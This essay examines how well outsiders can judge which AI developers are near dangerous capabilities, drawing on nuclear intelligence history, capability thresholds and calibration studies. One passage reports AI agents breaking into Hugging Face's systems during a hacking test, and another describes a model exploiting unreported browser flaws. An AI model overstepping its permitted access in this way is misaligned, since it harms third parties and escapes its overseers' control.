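# How well outsiders can judge which AI developers are near dangerous capabilities

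## What it means to be near a dangerous capability, and who is outside

A small number of companies, institutes and state projects train the world's most capable AI models. Their staff know, or can find out, what those models can do. Everyone else has to estimate it, including independent researchers, governments that regulate AI and rival states that fear falling behind. A government that learns late of a model able to break into power grids has little time to protect them, and one that wrongly believes a rival has such a model may rush to build its own when nobody else is doing so.

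A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if people misused it or lost control of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Examples of dangerous capabilities include breaking into well-defended computer networks and helping someone make a biological weapon. Automating AI research also counts because, although it hurts nobody by itself, it could bring every other capability sooner, perhaps before anyone can put safeguards in place.

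Some vocabulary is unavoidable. A *developer* is any organisation that trains AI models, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, released or not. *Training* is the process in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, the model's *weights*, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, measured in FLOP. Analysts count hardware in *H100-equivalents*, one unit being the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 manages at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of that peak, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes

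10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better tools, better instructions, extra training or more computation. A low score may therefore come from a weak model or from poor elicitation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that other people may put much more effort into elicitation than the company's own risk assessors do, and that tests therefore need a margin.

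### Where developers draw the line

Around the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers with a published policy on severe risks. These policies center on thresholds, each describing an ability that would call for new precautions. None of the twelve developers is Chinese, so the list provides no declared thresholds for some of the developers that Western governments most want to judge.

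OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company's policy is to stop developing a Critical model further until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
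| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole making of a biological threat through connected equipment |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research; one sign would be a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

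Other companies divide the same capabilities differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can substitute for scarce experts, of whom Anthropic thinks there may be hundreds in the world. For AI research, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress doubled in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, which is much more demanding than the word suggests. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 (three times the compute, used three times as efficiently), a year at double pace multiplies it by 81.

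Companies define dangerous capabilities differently and measure them against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help to a novice weapon-maker with the tools of 2021, Anthropic compares help with novel weapons with the best AI models of 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if both companies assessed it correctly. Each company also judges its own models, using terms that are open to interpretation, such as "meaningful" and "reasonably hardened". Automated research is the hardest of these capabilities for outsiders to assess, because much of the evidence is the speed of the developer's own work. Google says it may use this kind of internal information to decide whether it has reached its research thresholds.

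Google also has the most usable definition of "near". It sets *alert thresholds* below its critical levels to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Nearness in this sense is a matter of time, and depends on how far the model has to go, how fast models are improving, and how long it will be until the next assessment. Outsiders look later and less often than the developer does, so they should raise the alarm earlier, by about three months if they hear about new models three months late.

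### Four questions that get run together

"This developer is near a dangerous capability" can be a claim about what capabilities the developer has now, how soon it could gain more, whether it intends to, or whether it would release the result. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

An imaginary developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents, several hundred experienced researchers and no model anywhere near a threshold has *latency*, a term from nuclear policy for having the means to build a weapon soon without having built one. By the arithmetic above, its chips could get through a very large training run in a month. Preparing the data, recovering from failed runs and refining the model afterwards would add time, and an analyst can't tell from a chip count whether the team knows how to do this work well. An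 analyst who counts the hardware will call this developer close, while one who tests its released models will call it far away. They can both be right, because the first is estimating how soon the developer could build a dangerous model and the second is measuring what its existing models can do.

Neither of them has learned what the developer wants. It could use the same chips to run existing models for paying customers all year. Its plans can also change while its resources stay the same, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. During a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held some larger runs back for longer, restarting one of them on 28 August. Counting OpenAI's chips and staff would not have revealed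 these changes.

Intention also means something different here than in weapons work. States seldom build bombs by accident, but a developer that only wants a better programming assistant may end up with a model that finds security flaws, because much of the skill is the same and defenders want that skill too. So the question about intention is usually whether the developer means to keep improving the ability, which is separate from whether it wishes anybody harm.

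The opposite case is a developer that has already crossed a threshold with a *withheld model*, one that it has trained and may use internally but has not released. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The public could know about Astra's capability before the release only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Anyone judging the company by its products during those almost four weeks would have placed it at High, the rating of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one level too low.

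Even the question of whether OpenAI would release the result had a partial answer. OpenAI planned to restrict Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and widen access for defensive work later. Its published scores came from a version with that wider access. An ordinary customer who tried the same tasks would have been testing the product, including its refusals, and could easily have concluded that the model was weaker than it is.

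By November, the current state of at least one developer was public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment of the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI called it the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

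### Who counts as an outsider

An *outsider* is anyone who judges a developer without knowing all that the developer knows. Outsiders are in very different positions, mostly because some have more access than others.

Members of the public can read what companies publish and use what they sell. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain why the second of these tells them less than one might hope: safeguards on a commercial product can hide the model's true ceiling, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few runs for a statistically significant result. Open-source analysts have no more access than the public, but they have more skill and patience. They work from commercial satellite images, building permits, trade data and publications. (The name has nothing to do with open-source software.)

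Testers get access from the developer, on terms that the developer mostly sets. With *black-box* access, a tester can send requests to the model and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. *White-box* access is unrestricted and includes the ability to retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, where the tester misses a dangerous capability, and that more time and context also reduce false positives. Testers often have little time. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access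 on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. One of the versions it tested had no biological safeguards and is not available to customers. Such testers are only partly outsiders, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can tell everyone else.

Regulators can demand information that outside testers can only request. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. As enacted, both laws use training compute to help decide which models they cover, with thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in California and 10^25 in the EU. A regulator can use these thresholds to decide which developers to question before it knows what any model can do. But the thresholds don't mark the point at which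 models become dangerous, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a lot in ability.

Foreign intelligence services collect information without the developer's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting employees and breaking into networks. They sometimes learn things that the developer hides from its own government. During the Second World War, Soviet spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material out of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. The Soviets received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate people, which helped persuade them that the Americans had not planted a false one. Intelligence services often have this worry, and one may hold better evidence than any other outsider and still not know whether to believe it. It can also rarely publish that evidence for others to check.

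### What the nuclear record can be used for

States have been estimating one another's secret weapons programmes since the 1940s, and in many cases a test, an inspection, a defector or an opened archive later revealed what had been there. Historians can therefore check the old estimates, which overestimated some programmes and underestimated others. Few past guesses about AI developers can be checked this way yet, because most of the necessary facts are still inside the companies. This is the main reason to use the nuclear record, which shows how capable people with large budgets misjudge a hidden technical project. Biological weapons programmes are also a useful comparison, and in some ways they resemble AI more closely, because the equipment has innocent uses and success produces no conspicuous event like a nuclear test.

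A nuclear bomb needs *fissile material*, whose atoms can sustain a chain reaction by splitting and releasing neutrons that split others. In practice this means uranium-235 or plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, so a state that uses uranium has to enrich it, usually to around 90%, and today would normally do so with thousands of centrifuges. A state that uses plutonium leaves uranium in a reactor until some of it turns into plutonium, then separates the plutonium chemically. A reactor gives off heat and is hard to hide, whereas a centrifuge hall can look like any other industrial building. Making fissile material took most of the Manhattan Project's effort, and a state that can make it but has not built a bomb is the standard example of latency.

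The comparison between bomb programmes and AI developers weakens in at least three places. Most AI developers are companies that sell what they make. They publish test scores and release their models to millions of customers, which gives outsiders a kind of evidence that no bomb programme ever offered. They also have reasons to overstate what their models can do, because powerful models attract customers and investors, and reasons to understate it, because a model that crosses a capability threshold brings delay and expense.

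Models can also be copied. Every kilogram of plutonium has to come out of some reactor, so an analyst who knows the reactors can put a ceiling on the number of bombs. An analyst who knows who trained a model can't rule out that others have it too. The Soviet Union had the American bomb design in 1945, but it had to produce plutonium before it could test its first bomb in 1949. Someone who steals a model's weights needs chips to run them, but doesn't face comparable years of production. A rival can also gain some of a model's capabilities without stealing its weights by *distillation*, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs.

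Finally, no single event shows that a developer has reached a dangerous capability. Other states can usually detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, but OpenAI had to judge from several kinds of evidence that Astra had crossed the Critical line. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, but staff worried that the answers might have been in its training data. They built a new set from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and while working on it Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. OpenAI had the model throughout and still took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm yes.

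## How accurate nuclear estimates have been

Most people know nuclear intelligence through its failures, above all the claims about Iraq's weapons that preceded the 2003 invasion. These failures are a poor sample for judging accuracy, because legislatures are much more likely to hold hearings when an agency gets something wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that American agencies checked whether analysts had followed good methods and held post-mortems on notable errors, but had never systematically compared their estimates with what happened. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the main US estimates from 1952 to 1967, considered the question of their accuracy "almost impossible to answer".

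Declassified files have let a few political scientists partly assess how accurate US estimates of foreign nuclear programmes were. One found nearly 80 percent of US judgments correct and another well over 90 percent, while two others found that the United States overestimated programmes more often than it got them right. (An *overestimate* puts a programme further along, or nearer its goal, than it is, and an *underestimate* does the reverse.) The findings conflict mostly because the studies counted different things.

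### Judgments about intentions

In the most transparent count, *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Nicholas Miller scored judgments about whether foreign countries wanted nuclear weapons. The judgments came from US National Intelligence Estimates of 1957 to 1966, which give the joint view of the American intelligence agencies. Miller counted a judgment as correct if the agencies put the odds of an event above 50 percent and it happened within the period covered, usually ten years, or if they put the odds below 50 percent and the event did not happen. Miller used an existing list of states that pursued nuclear weapons to decide what had happened. Miller left out another 54 judgments that used words such as "could", "might" or "possibly", because no outcome could prove them wrong. The same rule would exclude OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber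 capability in Astra.

Of the 199 testable judgments, 156 (78 percent) were right. Accuracy was 39 percent for 1957 and 56 percent for 1958. It rose to 92 percent in 1960 and averaged 87 percent from then until 1966.

A score like this is hard to interpret without knowing how often the true answer was "yes". Suppose analysts make 100 judgments about whether a country has a weapons programme, and in five cases it does. Someone who always answers "no" is right 95 times but never gives a warning. A second analyst spots four of the five programmes and raises ten false alarms. This analyst is right only 89 times, but most governments would rather have the four warnings. To compare the two, one needs to know what share of the real programmes each analyst catches and how often each raises a false alarm.

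Miller's online appendix has enough detail to work out both:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable judgments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 21 (49%) | 135 (87%) |
| Correct if the answer were always "no" | 25 (58%) | 100 (64%) |
| Real cases caught | 14 of 18 (78%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| False alarms where nothing happened | 18 of 25 (72%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

In the late 1950s, American analysts would have scored better by answering "no" every time. By the 1960s they comfortably beat that rule, entirely because they raised fewer false alarms. They continued to miss nearly one in four real cases. The 199 cases are individual judgments, and many are about the same country, so they amount to far fewer than 199 independent tests. West Germany and Japan account for 20 judgments each, and China for 15.

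Miller attributes the improvement to learning. In 1960 the CIA reviewed the validity of its 1958 estimate, and accuracy rose most for countries that the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958. The appendix gives reasons to doubt the rival explanations. Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, began in 1959, but it concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates improved for Western Europe and Japan. President Kennedy took more interest in the subject than Eisenhower had, but he took office after the improvement. Analysts' language did not become vaguer either. The result holds when Miller uses a different list of which states pursued weapons. An estimate from 1974 scored 89 percent.

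It is less clear how well this learning would transfer to a rival's secret project. The countries that analysts repeatedly misjudged in the 1950s and later got right were all friendly to the United States: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Estimates about adversaries were no less accurate overall, but most adversaries were easy to judge because the Soviet Union would not let its East European allies build a bomb. A government judging AI companies on its own territory is closer to the situation in which American analysts improved than a government judging a rival's companies.

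### Forecasts of how many states would get the bomb

Forecasts of the worldwide trend have a much worse reputation. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) describes the secret memorandum Kennedy was relying on, which came from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India tested a device in 1974, South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them, and the other four never built any.

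Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts and found them persistently inaccurate. Most were too pessimistic, and the independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, because independent researchers make many of the public estimates.

Yet the judgments from 1963 that Miller scored were 85 percent correct. The memorandum helps explain how both can be true. For each country, McNamara's table gave the number of years to a first test and the strength of its motivation. Canada, for example, was one or two years away but had "very low" motivation. The number of years measures latency, and anyone who reads it alone will expect many new nuclear states, whereas the motivation ratings point to only a few.

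The intelligence agencies made a similar distinction that June in *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, which examined eight candidates: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. As Lavoy recounts, they concluded that all eight had the physical and financial resources to develop a nuclear force within a decade, but that probably only China had started a weapons programme. Three of the eight went on to build weapons, so the list was a large overestimate if read as a forecast of new nuclear powers. It was reasonable as a statement about resources, but the agencies undercounted the countries that had already started, since Israel was secretly at work. A list of AI developers with enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP is easy to misread as a forecast in the same way.

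Kennedy and McNamara also spoke of what "might" happen. Miller's rules exclude forecasts worded that way, so the best-known overprediction in the field would not lower anyone's score.

It is also hard to judge how wrong these forecasts were, because governments acted on them. Worry about proliferation helped persuade Kennedy to seek a ban on atmospheric tests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and 57 states had joined it by the end of 1970. Lavoy credits American policy with slowing the spread considerably. If that is right, the forecasts were wrong partly because governments heeded the warnings, though nobody can say how much of the error this explains. AI forecasts will be hard to judge for the same reason whenever a warning leads a developer to delay a model.

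American analysts also changed what they counted as proliferation. Earlier analysts had looked almost entirely at weapons, but by the 1980s analysts were also counting the spread of sensitive materials and facilities. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of proliferation* that the metaphor of "proliferation" led most experts to accept a faulty account of nuclear history without question.

### Counting programmes and counting estimates

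A third way to measure accuracy is to give each weapons programme a single verdict. In *Misunderestimation*, Montgomery and Mount (2006) examined US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates, and blamed this mainly on the influence of existing policy on analysts. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that by 2010 Montgomery counted nine of 16 programmes as overestimated. A later version of the work appeared in a journal issue on nuclear intelligence. In their introduction to that issue, *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, Bowen, Dover and Goodman conclude that the United States was wrong more often than right about when a country might develop a nuclear capability.

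Alexander Bollfrass (2018), writing for Good Authority, reports a far more favourable result from a comparison of American, British, West German and East German estimates from the Cold War. He found that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, with the Americans slightly ahead, while half of the West and East German estimates were wrong. Large errors were rare, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

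The article gives no sample size and does not explain how Bollfrass scored an estimate, so the 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. An agency could score high by correctly judging many countries that nobody seriously suspected, yet provide little warning, like the analyst in the example who always answers "no". The gap between the agencies is more informative, provided that they were judging similar countries. Better spying does not fully explain that gap. In *Blinded by Belief*, a Belfer Center talk, Bollfrass said that East Germany's Stasi was spectacularly successful at collecting secrets in West Germany, but its analysts had to interpret them through official ideology and formed a distorted picture of West German nuclear ambitions.

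Montgomery's nine out of 16 and Bollfrass's 90 percent can both be right, because the first counts programmes and the second counts individual estimates. If an agency estimated the progress of 16 programmes 20 times each, and its only errors were two overestimates for each of nine programmes, it would have overestimated nine out of 16 programmes but still been right in 302 of its 320 estimates, or 94 percent. Montgomery and Mount also studied only states that may have tried to build a bomb, so their tally leaves out the many countries that were easy to identify as not trying.

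This arithmetic reconciles the scores but doesn't explain why the errors run in different directions. That difference comes partly from the period covered. Miller's figures contain 18 false alarms and four misses for 1957–58, but eight false alarms and 13 misses for 1960–66. Bollfrass's ratio of ten to one covers the years after this reversal and also reflects more misses than false alarms, though by a much wider margin than Miller's.

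Analysts may also make the two errors at different stages of a programme. If they don't know that a programme exists, they will underestimate it by default. Once they know, they may expect it to go more smoothly than it does and predict a bomb too soon. The same country can therefore be an example of both errors. Montgomery counted North Korea as overestimated, while Bollfrass names it among the countries whose abilities US intelligence underestimated. The verdict on an old estimate can also change. Part of Montgomery's case was that American claims in the early 2000s about a North Korean uranium enrichment programme looked dubious, but in November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a working enrichment plant.

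How far ahead a forecast looks also matters. American agencies failed to warn of particular North Korean tests, but Bollfrass notes that decades earlier they had predicted roughly when the country would be able to hit the US mainland. That prediction was useful for planning missile defences, but not for anyone who needed to know what would happen in the next few months. A government preparing for dangerous AI needs both kinds of warning, and a good record on one is weak evidence about the other.

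A correct estimate can still arrive too late to use. The United States discovered Israel's nuclear complex near Dimona in late 1960, at least two years after construction began. Historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* suggest that earlier pressure on Israel's foreign suppliers might have stopped the project. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, lists two tests besides accuracy that intelligence organisations use: whether the analysts followed sound methods, and whether their work affected a decision.

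### What accurate estimates had in common

Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and that agencies were especially likely to misread programmes that also produced nuclear energy. Collecting more information about big programmes did not seem to make up for their complexity. Leading AI developers, whose commercial and dangerous work overlap, resemble these harder cases.

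Estimates were better where the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that monitors civilian nuclear material, inspected more strictly. Bollfrass thinks that inspectors make secret work much harder to hide, even if they only check the accounts of declared sites. The correlation alone can't show that this is the reason, because there may be a less encouraging one. Governments with nothing to hide are more willing to accept strict inspection, and "no weapons programme" is then both the obvious estimate and the correct one.

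Estimates were less accurate for nuclear programmes that relied more on imports, which is surprising, since foreign purchases ought to leave a trail. British and American intelligence were already watching Abdul Qadeer Khan when he began buying equipment for Pakistan's programme, and both still underestimated Pakistan. Purchases can also lead analysts to overestimate a programme. Koch reports Montgomery's finding that clandestine foreign help was often of poor quality, and that many of the states that tried and failed to build a bomb had received a lot of it. Analysts who track AI chips across borders also risk underestimating the buyers. They should be less likely to overestimate them, because an advanced chip is a standard product that usually works when it arrives.

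Analysts learned from formal commitments mostly by looking at which restrictions a government refused to sign. They inferred from these refusals which options the government wanted to keep, and they did not take its promises at face value. Outsiders could read an AI developer's safety policy in the same way, by looking at which limits it leaves out, although a company may also avoid a commitment simply because its lawyers dislike it.

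Bollfrass's study of American, British and West German estimates of India and Argentina, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, supports this last pattern. It found that a state's attitude to the international rules gave essential clues to its intentions, though more information about intentions did not in itself make estimates more accurate. It also found that agencies habitually exaggerated the danger only when they expected an arms race. Many officials already describe AI as a race, so agencies may exaggerate the danger from AI developers too.

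Knowing the subject also helped forecasters. *Long range subjective probability* describes forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of five, ten and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

### How sure the estimators were

Anyone who uses an estimate also has to decide how far to trust its stated confidence. An analyst is *well calibrated* if the things they call 90 percent likely turn out to be true about 90 percent of the time. American estimators were poorly calibrated in 1957–58. They presented 14 of the judgments in Miller's sample from those years as certain, and only six came true. For 1960–66, 29 of the 31 judgments presented as certain came true.

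The largest test of calibration among national security officials is a more recent study, Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). It surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners who were attending defence colleges. The officials made 63,130 estimates of how likely it was that statements about world affairs were true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

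Friedman measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to everything earns 0.25. Someone who says 90 percent about statements that are true 57 percent of the time can expect

0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.35,

which is worse than professing complete ignorance. The officials averaged 0.28 overall, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. They did know something, because the statements they considered likelier were true more often. But they claimed so much certainty that it cancelled out what they knew, and 96 percent would have scored better by being less sure of every answer.

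Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a claim was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 percent, but across the experiment they came to 110. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a claim might be true than why it might be false. An adviser who asks colleagues how likely it is that a rival developer has automated its research will probably get too high a number. Friedman recommends making people divide their probability among several explanations for the evidence, which here might include automated research, a better product, more staff or a good month.

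These were quick answers to a survey, whereas published estimates go through research and review. That may be why Friedman's results differ from those of David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who studied 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them too cautious. Friedman advises officials to treat something that seems likely as closer to 60 percent than 90. This is sensible for a hunch, but adjusting a carefully reviewed estimate in the same way could lose good information.

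Overconfidence was also fairly easy to reduce. A randomly selected group of officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They then averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it. Most people who estimate the abilities of AI developers don't get this much feedback, and many of their public judgments lack the date and probability needed to score them later.

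## Why some weapons programmes were underestimated

By Bollfrass's count, underestimates of nuclear programmes have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Secrecy explains part of this. But declassified estimates and official post-mortems show that in several well-known cases, analysts set aside a reported fact that pointed to the right answer because it conflicted with a calculation they trusted more.

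### An assumed timetable

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Its analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked in the Manhattan Project's own intelligence section. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows their estimates over three years:

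| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The analysts' estimates of Soviet atomic progress became less accurate the longer they worked on them. They had almost no direct evidence. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that analysts still had to project Soviet progress from American, British and Canadian experience.

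In a report of June 1947, analysts used the American timeline to estimate the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. They believed the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months later, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

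This estimate was quite good. The first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later, so the analysts had the interval roughly right but assumed it began about five months later than it did. They erred in treating the American pace as the worst case and expecting the Soviets to be much slower. Steury criticises them for ignoring what the Soviets gained from espionage, from captured German scientists and from knowing that a bomb could work. Espionage alone saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr (2009). The Soviets may have needed all this help just to match the American pace.

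The analysts expected delay mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the rich foreign ores and restricted exports of equipment. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had only about 2,700 tons of uranium, counting reserves and material in hand. Western analysts did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946.

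Analysts who underestimated the Soviet nuclear programme had a strong hint of its size. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it had begun making very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, at least six times what the United States made in a year and enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In their June 1947 report, the analysts acknowledged that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because the estimated uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. That summer the source supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a known uranium plant near Moscow, and the analysts still did not change their estimate of the reserves.

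The error came to light after 3 September 1949, when an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. Burr notes that this was the detection system's 112th alert and that the first 111 all had natural causes. On 20 September, while scientists were confirming the result, CIA analysts who had little contact with them produced a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

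Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes how in 1945 he consulted the companies that had built the American plants. A DuPont official said that Soviet workers were so unskilled that they "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". But the president of DuPont, which had built the American plutonium works, thought the Soviets would need "at least four or five years" to build such a plant if they had the basic plans. Soviet spies obtained much of what was needed, and the Soviets built a bomb in four years. Groves's first-hand knowledge of how hard the work had been seems to have made him a worse judge of how fast someone else could repeat it. Staff at a leading AI developer could misjudge their rivals in the same way.

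Historians disagree about why nobody corrected the estimate. Vince Houghton blames the United States' decision to break up its centralised wartime system for atomic intelligence. *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Houghton's book by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, finds this unconvincing because American teams learned the truth about Germany's bomb project by following an invading army into German laboratories, which they could not do in the Soviet Union. Two of the reviewers also blame the exclusion of outside scientists, who might have challenged the assumptions. The subject's low priority probably contributed too. Steury counts about 80 estimates by the responsible CIA office between 1946 and 1949, none specifically about Soviet atomic energy.

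An analyst who calls a rival AI developer two years behind because it lacks chips is reasoning much as these analysts did. The rival knows the leader's results are possible, and it can read papers, hire experienced people and train on the leader's outputs. It may also have smuggled or rented chips that the analyst hasn't counted. If a developer releases a model that seems too good for its known chips, as many people thought China's DeepSeek did in January 2025, the chip count is as suspect as the developer's claims.

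### An unexpected technical route

American analysts saw much more of China's programme than they had of the Soviet one. By August 1964 satellites had photographed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor, a remote site in western China, with bunkers and places for instruments around it. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (26 August 1964) concluded that this was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months, but that China would not have enough fissile material by then, so the test would probably come after the end of 1964. China tested a bomb on 16 October.

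The analysts based their date on a reactor at Baotou, the only one they had found in China that could make plutonium for weapons. Construction visible in photographs suggested that the reactor had started running no earlier than late 1963. They allowed at least 18 months to produce the plutonium and prepare a device, which made mid-1965 the earliest possible date. Every step was reasonable, but the Chinese device used uranium-235 instead of plutonium. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes officials' surprise when the Air Force's technical evidence showed this.

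The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that used *gaseous diffusion*, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers that the lighter uranium-235 crosses slightly faster. American analysts knew about the plant but thought it was incomplete. They saw a problem with this view, since it was "incongruous", they wrote, to prepare a test site without having a device nearly ready. They explained this by saying that Chinese programmes often advanced unevenly and that such a remote site needed an early start. They also admitted that they might have missed a source of material, but they were mainly thinking of a second reactor, and they had photographed only about half of the places that might suit one.

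More information again made the estimate worse. In July 1963 the agencies thought a test could come as early as the beginning of 1964. According to *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963), a normal number of difficulties would delay it to late 1964 or 1965. This range included the true date, although the analysts expected the wrong kind of bomb. New photographs then showed that the reactor at Baotou, which turned out to have nothing to do with the first test, had started later than they had supposed, so they predicted a later date.

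Four months after China's first nuclear test, US analysts were still guessing how China had enriched the uranium. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) suggested that China had partly enriched it at Lanzhou and finished the job by an electromagnetic process. This was wrong, but it shows that the analysts considered the electromagnetic process practical in 1965. By 1990, when Iraq was using the process, most experts had dismissed it.

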